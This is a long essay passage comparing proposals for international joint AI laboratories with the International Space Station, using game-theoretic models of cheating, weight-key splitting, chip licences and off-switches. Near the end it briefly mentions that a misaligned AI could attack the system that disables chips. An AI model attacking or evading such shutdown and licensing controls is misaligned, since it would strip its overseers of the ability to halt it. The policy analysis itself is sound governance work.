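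Russia got better terms on the space station, where it kept its own laboratories, but MacAskill's rules would make it easier for an outside country to take part. On the station, any one partner can block an outside country from using a laboratory. In Intelsat for AGI, excluding a country that was willing to pay and obey the rules would be a major decision, so the United States couldn't exclude China without substantial support from its allies.

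### A worldwide monopoly

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a laboratory that would be the only place where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. Each member country would ban all other training runs above a set amount of compute. Cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of their customers' training runs, would have to block any above the limit, and members would check that the others were enforcing the ban. Members could also keep a register of advanced chips, and would refuse to sell the chips, or the means to make them, to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Work on more specialised AI, such as programs that read medical scans, could continue as before.

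The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to build safer versions of them, with clear limits and workings that people could understand. It would then move slowly on to more powerful models. If it couldn't prove a model safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence or a scientific breakthrough. MacAskill would have the laboratory outspend private companies to get well ahead of them, whereas MAGIC could move slowly because nobody else could legally overtake it.

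The ban relies on compute as a guide to how capable a model is. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of chips, so members would have to keep lowering the limit. The laboratory's own discoveries could add to the problem, because a method that made a small, safe model more capable might also work on a large, unsafe one if it leaked. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet the research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

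Hausenloy and colleagues would also make the laboratory one of the most secure places on Earth. Scientists would work in separate groups on systems with no internet connection, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. They cite the Manhattan Project as an example of strict secrecy in an organisation of about 130,000 people, although Soviet spies infiltrated it.

Any country could join MAGIC, perhaps with the United States and China leading the way. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medicines, but only carefully selected researchers would work on the most advanced models. It makes sense to admit countries more freely than scientists, because the ban works better with more members but each additional person in the laboratory makes a leak more likely.

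Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether governments would accept such a ban, though they suggest that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans. They also do not propose a voting rule. This is a serious gap, because the laboratory would be the world's only legal developer of advanced AI, and somebody would have to decide when a model was safe enough to release and who could use it first.

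The station is a weak precedent for a monopoly because its partners never tried to prevent anyone else from building a space station, and China eventually built one. Supporters of MAGIC have found a closer comparison in biology. An article in TIME likens the plan to how governments handle lethal pathogens, banning the engineering of the most dangerous germs or confining it to high-security laboratories, while most drug research continues under ordinary supervision.

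Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, also take high-security biology as a precedent, but for how a joint laboratory might work and make decisions. Their example is Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists study viruses such as Ebola in sealed rooms. Their plan covers protection against leaks and what to do if the laboratory discovers a threat to global security. They also compare the joint laboratory with a national "AGI Manhattan Project".

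A joint AI laboratory could learn from the access and emergency routines of Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where biologists have long experience of containing dangerous germs. But most of these laboratories belong to individual countries, so they offer little guidance on how rivals should vote or divide the results. Their precautions are also mainly designed to prevent germs from escaping, whereas a joint AI laboratory would have to guard against its own members trying to take the model.

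### A laboratory for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published *Building CERN for AI* in January 2025 in response to von der Leyen's idea of a CERN for AI. The plan aims to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign AI. The founding members would be the countries of the European Union and the wider European Economic Area, with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

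The laboratory would try to make general-purpose AI more trustworthy and help European companies to use it. At least a quarter of its staff spending and compute would go to basic research, such as finding out what happens inside a model or designing models with mathematical limits on what they can do. The laboratory would also train large models and develop applications and hardware. CFG wants it to take big risks, and would be happy if only a tenth of its research programmes met their goals, provided those had a large enough effect.

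Each country would have one representative on the governing board, with voting power that could depend partly on how much the country had invested. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, whose size the founders would negotiate. The European Commission might have a seat to break ties. The board would appoint the director and approve important decisions about building and releasing models. CFG would keep the board out of daily management so that governments could not steer money to their own industries. Companies could advise but would have no control.

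CFG has the clearest rule for who could use the results, with access depending on how dangerous a model is. The laboratory would begin by publishing its models so that small companies could build on them. If a model was too risky to publish, perhaps because it could help with cyberattacks, the laboratory would license the weights to approved companies. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and run those models for customers.

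Full members would have votes and could take part in the most sensitive research, while partial members would work only on less sensitive projects. A member that gave away technology without permission or deliberately obstructed the laboratory could lose its vote, its access and eventually its membership. CFG thinks that international institutions often lack such rules, and points to Russia's veto at the United Nations. The space station's agreement has no procedure for expelling a partner either. This omission may have helped the station survive 2022, when its Western partners could have come under strong pressure to expel Russia.

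CFG would set up the laboratory as a joint undertaking, a type of public-private partnership under European law. EuroHPC, the European supercomputing body, took this form and began operating ten months after its formal proposal. A new treaty organisation would probably take years to set up, just as the space station's agreement took years to come into force.

Some European researchers think the Commission has adopted the name "CERN for AI" without the substance. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Irgens and Hoos call for a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries to build a proper one. They want it to restore Europe's technological sovereignty, which is reasonable but a different aim from reducing tension between the United States and China. CFG proposes no limits on developers outside its laboratory, and wants the laboratory to be able to work on the world's most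 advanced models one day. It hopes other developers would copy the laboratory's safety standards, but the laboratory might also become another competitor in the race.

### Bringing the rival in

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that it is easier to begin with allies because a small group can agree more quickly and restrictions on sharing sensitive technology are less of an obstacle. But Forethought accepts that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war. Their compromise is to give a few founders full access to the technology and offer others more limited membership later. MacAskill also prefers a coalition of democracies because each government would fear the others and insist on checks and balances. However, China might see this coalition as an alliance against it.

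The space station's partners began as a group of allies, later admitted Russia and never admitted China. Neither China's separate station nor the Soviet Union's satellite network was much of a threat, but a separate AGI project could be. The members of a laboratory that leaves China out therefore have to persuade China to stop building frontier models or find a way to make it stop.

Starting with allies and inviting China later would probably be easier than starting with both rivals, and the station's history suggests this order can work. But Russia joined before the first module launched, and its experience and hardware gave it a large role from the start. China would be taking a minority stake in an organisation whose founders had already divided the votes. By then it might also have spent so much on its own models that joining had little appeal.

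| Design | Members | Purpose | Votes | Access to results | Rules for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China laboratory | United States and China | Build the best model and end the race | None specified | A version for each country and roughly equal compute | None specified |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; others, including China, can buy in | Build safe AGI, then superintelligence | US 52%; major decisions need two-thirds of votes and six founders | Profits according to investment; use of approved models | Benefits for countries that respect the training limit; no AI trade for the rest |
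| MAGIC | Open to all countries | Develop advanced AI slowly and safely | None specified | Members share benefits; few people see the research | No advanced AI development; no advanced chips from members |
| European CERN for AI | EU and EEA countries, with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Trustworthy AI and a stronger European industry | Partly by investment; supermajority for major decisions | Published, licensed or kept in-house, depending on danger | Partial membership for some; no limits on their own AI |
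| Space station | United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada | Civil research in orbit | Consensus, with NASA deciding some disputes | Fixed shares; Russia keeps its own laboratories | Every partner must agree before they can use a laboratory |

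## Would a joint laboratory stop its members racing?

A joint laboratory would give the United States and China less reason to race for as long as both believed it was working. But each would still be tempted to run a better project in secret, especially when the laboratory was close to building a system that would give its owner a decisive advantage. How much this temptation matters depends mostly on how far ahead one country could get before the other noticed.

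### The argument in three steps

The strongest case that it would work comes from Goldstein and Salib, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A leader can end its own lead at any time, because copying its best model for a rival costs almost nothing.
2. A promise to share isn't credible, because the leader could keep a better model back.
3. If a laboratory that both countries own makes the best model in the world, neither needs the promise.

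They conclude that the only sacrifice in making peace this way is "giving up a shot at ruling the world". Each step of their argument is partly right but leaves something out.

### Does sharing a model end a lead?

Two countries that copy the same weights start with equally good models, but they can still differ a great deal in what they do with them. This is partly why Goldstein and Salib want the compute for running the model to be split equally.

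Unequal compute is a bigger problem because a country can also use its copies of the shared model to build the next one. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States could run five million copies of the shared model and China one million. If the United States used half of its copies for AI research, it would have two and a half times as many artificial researchers as China would have if it used every copy. The country with more chips could soon have a better model without breaking its promise to share the first one.

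Each side would also adapt the model for its armed forces. Goldstein and Salib propose separate versions of the model to suit each country's politics and values, but the same kind of extra training could teach it to plan missile strikes or look for weaknesses in a particular enemy's networks. Neither country would be cheating, since neither would have agreed to give up its army. The country with better military data, or with officers more willing to rely on AI, would gain more from the shared model.

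A trick that fools one version of the model might well fool the other, and both armed forces would know the original in detail. Each would therefore have a reason to change its own version as much as it could and to hide the changes.

This would still be better than a race to superintelligence. Two countries that tune the same model differently are in something like the ordinary military competition they are already in. The unequal compute is more worrying because it could bring back the lead that the laboratory was supposed to end.

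### Could the countries simply promise to share?

Rivals usually keep agreements because each can retaliate if the other cheats. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that this may not work for AI, because a single breach could make the cheater too powerful for anyone to retaliate. A bare promise to share might therefore hold for years and then fail when it mattered most. Their paper compares ways of governing AI and contains no mathematical model, but it supports the second step of the argument.

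Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager are more hopeful in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a preliminary paper that does contain a formal model. Two countries, one of them ahead, compete over an unlimited number of rounds. In each round, either can fund research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both. One discovery will eventually turn out to be transformative AI, but nobody knows in advance which one. In every later round, the country that made it benefits and the other is harmed.

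The leader can offer to pass on one older discovery each time it makes a new one, provided the laggard stops its own research. The gap between them then stays the same. If either breaks the deal, they go back to competing for good.

The leader keeps its word because the laggard always stays close enough to start racing again. Paying the laggard money instead can fail because the leader pulls further ahead while it pays, until it no longer needs to pay. A laggard that foresees this won't accept the deal.

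Whether a deal holds can depend on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself. When they reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the leader won't share at any gap, because it no longer fears a race enough. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier, at least under these assumptions. Some deals survive even when the laggard can do research in secret, for instance when the breakthrough is probably a long way off or accidents are very harmful.

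So a promise to share is not always worthless, and Goldstein and Salib may dismiss it a little too quickly. But the deal in the model is much smaller than theirs, because the leader never shares the final breakthrough. A joint laboratory would offer the laggard far more and so give it less reason to cheat, but the leader would have to give up sole possession of the final breakthrough, which is what made the deal attractive to it.

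Merging the two countries' laboratories would also weaken the threat that, in the model, deters the leader from cheating. If China put its best AI company into the joint laboratory and later suspected the Americans of cheating, it would need researchers and chips of its own to start racing again. But a team kept in reserve for this purpose would look to the Americans very much like a secret programme.

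### A better model in secret

The third step requires the laboratory to stay ahead of everyone. Goldstein and Salib expect it to do so because it would offer the highest pay and have the most compute in the world. These advantages would probably keep it ahead of an independent competitor, but a member's secret project would start with the laboratory's own weights and methods, then add its own discoveries without sharing them.

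Suppose the laboratory used 10²⁷ operations to train a model, and one member then secretly trained its copy with another 10²⁶. That member's model would have 10% more training than its partner's, and the member would have done only the extra training alone. More training doesn't guarantee a better model, but a member that receives everything the laboratory produces could try to get ahead with relatively little computation of its own.

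The laboratory's researchers may be even more valuable to a secret project than its model weights. A researcher who has spent two years there knows which ideas failed, which nobody can learn from a finished model. A government could send scientists to the laboratory for a while and then call them home to work on the secret project. A few departures would not prove that this was happening, because researchers often change jobs.

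Defenders can reply that a serious secret programme would be hard to hide. Stafford and Trager think that large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that others would probably notice, and that a little cheating might not do much harm. This argument is plausible while progress depends on enormous training runs, but it is less reassuring if the secret project starts from the best model in the world and that model can do much of the research.

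### When would cheating pay?

A simple example with invented numbers shows what the laboratory is up against. A member gains G if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses L if its partner catches it, which happens with probability p. On average, cheating is worth:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

The expected gain from cheating is negative only if p, the chance of detection, is greater than G/(G + L). With G = 10 and L = 5, p must exceed 10/15, or two in three.

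| Illustrative case | G | L | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Larger gain | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Larger gain, heavier penalty | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Decisive military advantage | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Decisive military advantage, heavier penalty | 100 | 50 | 67% |

The prospect of a decisive military advantage raises G enormously. If a government believed that reaching superintelligence first would let it dominate the world, almost any realistic chance of racing without being caught would look worth taking.

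The International Space Station never had to stop its members from secretly competing for a military lead. The United States and Russia kept their missile programmes outside the partnership, so neither could have gained such a lead by cheating on the station itself. A partner that secretly built a better module would have gained only a better place for experiments such as growing crystals. Because the gain from cheating (G) was close to zero, even a small chance of embarrassment was enough to deter it, and the partners could manage without inspectors.

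The formula is too favourable to an AI laboratory, partly because it counts every detection as a success. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states must discover cheating early enough to stop it from changing the balance of power. If spies would need a year to find a secret project that needs only eight months to succeed, they would find it too late.

The formula also assumes that a cheater gains nothing if its partner catches it. But a member caught with a better model would still have it. If G = 10, L = 5 and the member kept half of G, the 5 it kept would cancel the penalty, and it would lose nothing overall by cheating even if detection were certain.

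The best reply is that the laboratory itself makes G smaller. A country that wins an open race may have superintelligence while its rival has nothing close, but a member that cheats on the laboratory would face a partner with the second-best model in the world, so its lead might last only a few months. Rendall and colleagues report that some writers also think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

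Whether a joint laboratory would stop its members racing depends on how much a lead of a few months would help them. In the formal model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. The laboratory might remove most of the reason to cheat if AI keeps improving at a steady pace. But if AI starts improving itself very quickly, a member could gain almost as much by leaving a few months early as it could have gained by winning the whole race.

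A sensible government arguably wouldn't cheat even if it could never be caught. In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, a country that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too. They don't expect penalties to prevent cheating, because they think no realistic commitment between states could outweigh a fear for survival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a related model in which two states each choose to race or pause, and calculates how large the losses must be before self-interest favours a moratorium.

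These arguments apply better to a joint pause than to a laboratory that is trying to build superintelligence. The laboratory's members would already have accepted the danger of building it together, so a member government might not think that finishing it alone would add much to the risk.

### Sharing the prize

Some formal models support the basic idea that competitors hurry less if the loser gets a share. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) concerns companies rather than countries, but its arithmetic is useful here. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe when someone deploys it, D the cost of a disaster and I the leader's fixed cost. If the follower receives a share S of the value, the payoffs are:

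Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

Being first is better than being second only if V is greater than I/((1 − 2S) × π). D does not appear in this condition because both competitors suffer the disaster whoever causes it. A worse disaster therefore does not make second place more attractive relative to first, although it might persuade both competitors to stay out of the race.

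The larger the follower's share, the more the prize must be worth before anyone wants to be first. If I is 10 and π is 0.8 (again invented numbers), the prize must be worth more than 12.5 when the follower gets nothing, more than 25 when the follower gets a quarter, and more than 62.5 when the follower gets 40%. If the two split the prize equally, neither gains by going first.

A joint laboratory offers this, which supports Goldstein and Salib's case. But the formula treats the share as fixed. A country considering leaving the laboratory is deciding whether its partner will get any share, and it will think hardest about this when V is highest.

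*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a similar model that also covers verification. In it, mutual checks on research slow the race while AGI is in development, but make the situation unstable near the end, when one side could break away. Sharing the prize can reduce that instability. This suggests that a laboratory and some form of inspection would each work better with the other.

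The matchmaking proposal would have pairs of companies pool their compute and check each other's compliance without an outside referee. With few competitors, each can watch the others more easily. But the model assumes that joint work creates extra value and that the partners divide the gain equally. The United States and China would have to negotiate that division, and the country with more chips would probably start by offering the other less than half.

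### If the laboratory broke up

Governments will judge a joint laboratory partly by what would happen if it failed. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that states will want to know they won't be worse off if an agreement breaks down.

The weaker partner would learn a great deal in the meantime. It would be hard to persuade Washington to accept the free exchange of ideas that Goldstein and Salib want. The United States already accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, according to the Associated Press, and the laboratory would give China more than any of those efforts could.

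If the laboratory then collapsed, it would leave two hostile countries almost level, which is a bad position in most of the models. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard prefers to race when the gap is very small, and a close contest also tempts teams to give up more safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up with the leader, which a joint laboratory would help it do.

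On the other hand, the weaker partner would also have learned how to avoid accidents. Stafford and Trager assume that a discovery poses no further accident risk to the country that receives it, because the leader has already tested it. A laggard working alone might repeat the leader's mistakes. A country that has nearly caught up also has less reason to attack its rival's data centres. It's not obvious which effect would be larger, and that may depend on how long the laboratory lasted before it failed.

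*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a useful way to compare designs. It models agreements that control AI chips to find which kind least improves the first defector's chance of winning the race. How quickly the other country recovers can matter as much as the defector's head start. If the rules are built into the chips, a country that has secretly prepared a way around them may get far ahead while the other is still trying to unlock its own chips.

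The stability of a joint laboratory depends partly on how much a member could gain by leaving first. Suppose the United States and China would each have an even chance of winning an open race. If most of the laboratory's data centres were in Texas, the United States might raise its chance to 80% by seizing them, while China would have to rebuild almost from nothing. If each country held half the chips and a full copy of the weights, leaving first might raise its chance by only a few percentage points. This even split would be more stable, but it would also give each member everything it needed for a secret project.

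### Rivals or allies?

A joint laboratory of rivals would remove the most dangerous competition if the arrangement lasted. If only allies joined, that competition would continue, and the laboratory would try to win it by a wide margin. Writing for Forethought, MacAskill favours a laboratory of allies. He argues that a large lead would give developers time to slow down and might ease the pressure to develop dangerous military uses. He would gladly accept AGI arriving sooner if its developers had more control over when to stop and start.

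In the best case that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, each advance makes the next one easier for whoever is in front, and the United States and the European Union together might pull so far ahead that even other great powers give up hope of catching them. Nobody would have to threaten those powers, because racing would be pointless. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that the great powers might find such an arrangement unacceptable.

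How China responds to the allies' lead would depend largely on timing. An overwhelming lead might discourage it from racing, but the allies would first have to build that lead, and a visibly growing lead gives China a reason to speed up, steal the model weights or attack. MacAskill also accepts that a project run by several governments might be slow enough to fall behind.

A laboratory of allies would also be easier to keep together, because its members have less to gain from cheating one another. But it would do little to reduce the rivalry that made people want a joint laboratory.

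### States left outside

Any joint laboratory would leave some countries out. If the United States and China built AI together, Russia would face two stronger powers with a technology it lacked, and Japan might wonder whether the United States would still defend it against China, its new partner. Few of the excluded countries could hope to overtake the laboratory, but they could try to steal from it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect poorer countries to be wary, since a few states could take control of an international body and keep its benefits for themselves.

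Countries are already under pressure to choose sides. Financial Express' *US vs China AI race enters new phase* reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to set up a Chinese-backed AI organisation in Shanghai. The United States has its own partnership, Pax Silica, for chips, minerals and other supplies. In August Reuters reported that Washington was preparing to tell dozens of countries that they couldn't belong to both. Kazakhstan already belonged to both. A laboratory of American allies would probably deepen this division, even if its founders didn't intend it to.

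MacAskill would make sure that countries outside the project benefit from it. He would offer them profits, trade and access to models, so that they have something to lose if they race, spy or steal weights. He would also promise them a fair share of any resources that become newly valuable. This approach makes sense for most countries, which have no prospect of building AGI and would otherwise get nothing.

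It is weaker for China, because the promise has the same problem as a promise to share models. Once the allies had superintelligence, they would no longer need China's restraint, and China could do little if they stopped paying. A very similar deal fails in Stafford and Trager's model, where the leader pays a laggard that is falling further behind.

MacAskill's divided weights and off-switches give some protection against bad faith, but they protect the allies from the United States. China would hold neither a part of the weights nor a switch. Giving China a switch would make the promise much more believable, but would also let China stop the project whenever it liked. The allies would then have something much closer to the laboratory of rivals they had hoped to avoid.

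## Could AI partners be made to depend on one another?

Neither the United States nor Russia could easily run the space station without the other, and Roach thinks this is the main reason their partnership survived its political crises. Members of an AI laboratory could depend on one another for chips, and perhaps for permission to run the model. But a member that had copied the model weights would need its partners much less. It could then attempt a breakout, which means leaving a joint project, or secretly copying its results, to go ahead alone.

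### Who keeps the station in orbit?

A trace of air at the station's altitude slows it down. Without regular pushes from a rocket engine, called reboosts, the station would sink and eventually fall to Earth. Roach writes that Russia supplies the thrusters and the United States supplies power from its solar panels, so the station was "designed for codependence". NASA's *The International Space Station*, updated in July 2024, lists other, less obvious jobs.

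| Job | Who does it | Could the other side take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the orbit and avoiding debris | Russian thrusters and Progress cargo craft | Partly, since American cargo craft can raise the orbit |
| Pointing the station from day to day | American gyroscopes | Russian thrusters already help when the gyroscopes reach their limits |
| Steadying the station when spacecraft dock | Russian thrusters | Not as of 2024 |
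| Electricity | Both, with the United States sending some to the Russian half | Partly |
| Communications | Mostly American relay satellites | Partly, through Russian satellites and ground stations, with gaps |
| Oxygen and removal of carbon dioxide | Both | Yes, but for a smaller crew |

Roach makes the arrangement sound more equal than it is. American electricity supplements what the Russian half produces, so losing it would leave the Russians short of power, while losing Russian propulsion would eventually bring down the whole station. The two halves can't simply separate, because they share too many connections and too much software. Neither agency trains its crew to run the other's half without help.

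The United States has been reducing its side of this dependence. In 2024 its only cargo craft available for reboosts was Northrop Grumman's Cygnus, which couldn't carry enough fuel for the long term and relied on Russian thrusters to hold the station steady while it pushed. SpaceX then built a kit with six propellant tanks and two engines that fits in the trunk of its Dragon cargo craft. A NASA manager quoted in Spaceflight Now's *Launch preview* (2025) said it gave Dragon about 1.5 times the reboost capability of a Progress. According to NASA (2025), the kit's first burn, on 3 September 2025, lasted about five minutes and raised the lowest point of the station's orbit by about a mile.

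Even the plan for disposing of the station involves both countries. NASA meant to use three Russian Progress craft to steer it into the Pacific, but decided they would give too little control. It has since ordered a modified Dragon for $843 million, not including the launch, and two Progress craft would assist it. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024) warns that without Russia's commitment to the plan, it is unclear whether NASA could bring the station down under control. Russia's promise in July 2026 to stay until 2030 makes this less worrying.

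### What depending on a partner has cost

The early station needed a Russian service module, later named Zvezda, for its living quarters and engines. Russia didn't have the money to finish it on time. According to *Russian Commitment and Cost Control Problems* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, NASA put the cost of protecting itself against Russian failures at $1.2 billion. That was three times the $400 million the United States had promised Russia in 1993.

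The US Naval Research Laboratory prepared an Interim Control Module that could have kept the station in orbit for a while. NASA also considered a permanent American propulsion module, but dropped it after the original design ran late and over budget (Wikipedia, *ISS Propulsion Module*). Russia launched Zvezda in July 2000, about two years late, and the interim module never flew.

NASA also had to pay for the Soyuz seats it relied on from 2011 to 2020. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019) reports that NASA paid about $3.9 billion for 70 seats on flights from 2006 to 2020. The price of a round trip averaged $55.4 million but rose from $21.3 million to $86 million, far more than inflation. NASA bought five of the seats from Boeing, which had received them from the Soyuz manufacturer to settle a dispute over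 a failed rocket venture.

Roach sees the Soyuz years as evidence that high break-up costs hold partners together, since the United States bought seats rather than abandon the station. But it was also paying to end its dependence on Russia. By August 2019 NASA had committed about $5.5 billion to new American crew vehicles, more than all 70 seats had cost, though it also wanted to encourage a private space industry. Still, the vehicles were late, and the inspectors warned that the American side of the station might soon have only one astronaut. NASA couldn't quickly order more Soyuz craft because each took three years to build, and its legal permission to pay Russia was about to expire.

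Russia's most recent failure was an accident. On 27 November 2025, a Soyuz carrying two Russians and an American took off safely from Baikonur in Kazakhstan but wrecked part of its launch pad, the only working one Russia had for sending crews to the station (The Moscow Times, 2026, *Russia Resumes Use of Space Launch Site Damaged in Accident*). Investigators found that nobody had properly secured a service platform under the rocket, and the force of the launch knocked it into the trench below (Davenport, 2026, *Progress MS-33 launches to ISS from repaired pad*).

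Anatoly Zak, who writes about the Russian space programme, relayed early estimates that repairs could take up to two years (SpacePolicyOnline, *Russia's Launch Pad Damaged After Soyuz MS-28 Launch*, 2025). Russia had no other pad to use, because its newer spaceport at Vostochny couldn't handle Progress and Kazakhstan was planning to turn the pad that had launched Yuri Gagarin into a museum. But Roscosmos found a spare platform from the 1970s, modified it and launched a Progress on 22 March 2026. It was the first Russian cargo flight to the station in more than six months (Zak, *Progress MS-33*, 2026).

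None of these problems began as a Russian attempt to blackmail the United States. A partner can cause trouble just by running out of money or failing to fasten a platform. Dependence makes leaving harder, but it also gives each government a good reason to look for a substitute. After enough years, one of them may find one.

### Looking for a module in AI

Advanced chips are probably AI's closest equivalent to Russian propulsion. Sastry and colleagues note that a few companies dominate the important steps of designing and making them. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the best chips. Even the United States would need years to replace these suppliers. Forethought suggests that allies could use this leverage by threatening to sell to China instead, or by buying as many chips as possible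 and offering them only to a joint project.

However, a country can own many chips that it can't make. Cutting off new supplies doesn't affect the chips it already has.

Suppose a joint laboratory has a million chips and receives another 100,000 each month. One member leaves with the 500,000 on its territory and gets no more. After a month, its former partners have a small advantage, with 600,000 chips. After a year they have 1.7 million, more than three times as many as the member that left. Losing new chips would be a serious punishment if the breakout took years, but it might not matter to a government that expected to reach superintelligence in three months. On the space station, Russia's partners would feel the effects of a missing fuel delivery much sooner than a departing laboratory member would feel the loss of new chips.

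Chip dependence would also be lopsided between the United States and China. China has some leverage over minerals, but it needs foreign chips and chip-making machines more than the United States needs anything comparable from China. The reader who replied to Roach's essay argued that Washington increasingly depends on Chinese scientists, engineering and supply chains, but treats that dependence as a security risk. Beijing responds to American restrictions by trying to become less vulnerable. Sastry and colleagues warn that restricting chip exports gives affected countries more reason to develop their own chips.

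Electricity is as necessary to an AI laboratory as it is to the station, but it wouldn't make members depend on one another in the same way. A data centre in Texas would use Texan electricity, which the Netherlands couldn't turn off. MacAskill expects power to be cheaper and easier to expand in the United States than in most of the other likely founding countries. That is a reason to build there, but doing so would strengthen the host's position.

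Members could instead spread the data centres among themselves. MacAskill would put half in the United States and half in the other eight founding countries, an average of about 6% each. If the project broke up, the United States would have eight times as much computing power as its average partner, and the other founders would match it only if all eight stayed together.

How much the partners needed one another would also depend on how they trained the model. If each site trained a complete copy on different data, and the sites regularly combined the results, every host would have the whole model. Engineers could instead put some of the model's layers in each country, so that every calculation had to pass through every country. Each country's share would then be much more like a space station module, because a country that left would take only part of the model and would have to train the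 missing layers again. But developers usually keep training chips close together because sending data between distant sites takes time, and splitting a model across three continents would leave the chips idle a lot of the time.

Roach also suggests exchanging staff and sharing datasets, though datasets are as easy to copy as model weights. Skilled people matter a great deal, and MacAskill thinks allied governments could threaten to ban their citizens from working on an American project. But researchers can take what they learn home. A laboratory could prevent this by teaching each country's staff only part of the system, as the space agencies do with their crews, but then fewer people would understand the whole model well enough to notice that it was dangerous. Staff exchanges would also bind the partners less as AI did more of the research.

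The comparison with the space station is hardest to apply to model weights, because a departing country could take a copy of them. Russia couldn't do that with the station's American solar panels. A country that left an AI laboratory with the weights would lose later versions and its partners' help, but the more capable the model was, the better the model could replace both.

The laboratory could avoid handing out the model's weights by running it centrally and letting members use it over the internet. It could then cut off a member that misbehaved. But the country hosting the model could cut off all the other members and keep the model for itself, so the dependence would not be mutual.

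### Splitting a key among nine founders

MacAskill proposes, if it proves technically feasible, encrypting the weights and distributing parts to the nine founders, so that nobody can unlock them unless at least six agree. The founders could encrypt the whole file with a single key and split the key using secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Cutting the file itself into nine pieces wouldn't work well, because each founder would have a usable piece of the model and they would need all nine to run it.

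The method is easiest to see with two people. Suppose the key is 7. The organiser draws the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at the key, and gives each person a point on it. One person gets the point where x is 1 and y is 10, and the other gets the point where x is 2 and y is 13. Together they can draw the line and find the 7. Either person alone could draw a line through their point to any key at all, so one point reveals nothing. (Real systems use a type of arithmetic in which every possible key remains equally likely.)

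For six founders out of nine, the organiser uses a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine:

y = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The five a's are random numbers. Any six founders can work out the curve and recover the key, but five can learn nothing about the key, however powerful their computers. Any four founders can therefore prevent its recovery by refusing to take part, because only five would remain. The designers could choose a different threshold, but raising it to make the weights harder to unlock would also let a smaller group block the project.

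| Founders needed to unlock | Fewest who can refuse |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 |

If each founder gets one share, 28 of the 84 possible groups of six founders exclude the United States. Its allies could then unlock the weights without it, even though MacAskill gives it enough votes to block any major decision. The United States would be unlikely to accept this. The organiser could solve the problem by requiring two keys, giving one to the United States and splitting the other among the remaining eight founders so that any five could recover it. The United States alone, or any four of the other founders together, could then keep the weights locked.

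A laboratory owned equally by Washington and Beijing would face a simpler but worse choice. Splitting the key to the weights would achieve nothing if either government could unlock them alone, but requiring both to agree would let either one lock the other out of a model they had built together.

### Off-switches and licences that run out

MacAskill would give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to the data centres' off-switches. He doesn't say whether one founder could act alone. If so, New Zealand could halt the whole project over an unrelated trade dispute, and a hacker would only have to fool the least careful of the nine governments. Requiring several founders to act together would make mistakes less likely but delay a shutdown in an emergency.

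A remote off-switch also needs a signal to reach the machine. A government planning to seize a data centre could cut its cables first. Sastry and colleagues describe a more promising system in which each chip holds a digital licence that a regulator periodically renews, and the chip stops working or slows down if the licence expires. The founders could renew the licences jointly. If each licence lasted a week, a country that seized the chips and cut the cables would have at most a week to use them.

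This would make the founders depend on one another regularly, as fuel deliveries do on the station, since each would need the others to keep renewing. They could also require joint approval before a large training run. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons, which take more than one authorised person to open. Each founder would need enough information to judge whether a run was safe, and some of that information might be secret.

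Sastry and colleagues called these ideas highly speculative in 2024, and thought some might be justified only in extreme cases. An enemy or a misaligned AI could attack the system that disables the chips. Spreading control among many parties makes it harder for one of them to act recklessly, but every party with a veto can also block useful work.

In August 2025 Nvidia also publicly rejected the idea of building kill switches into its chips, a few days after Chinese officials summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in chips it sold to China. If the Chinese government already suspects that American chips contain hidden switches, it might be even less willing to depend on chips that it knows contain them.

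### The country that owns the building

Splitting the key protects a model in storage, but a laboratory wants to use its model, probably continuously. To do that, it has to decrypt the weights, or load them into protected hardware, in a data centre in some country. That country's government can send soldiers into the data centre and, if the weights are unprotected in the chips' memory, copy them without any other founder's share of the key.

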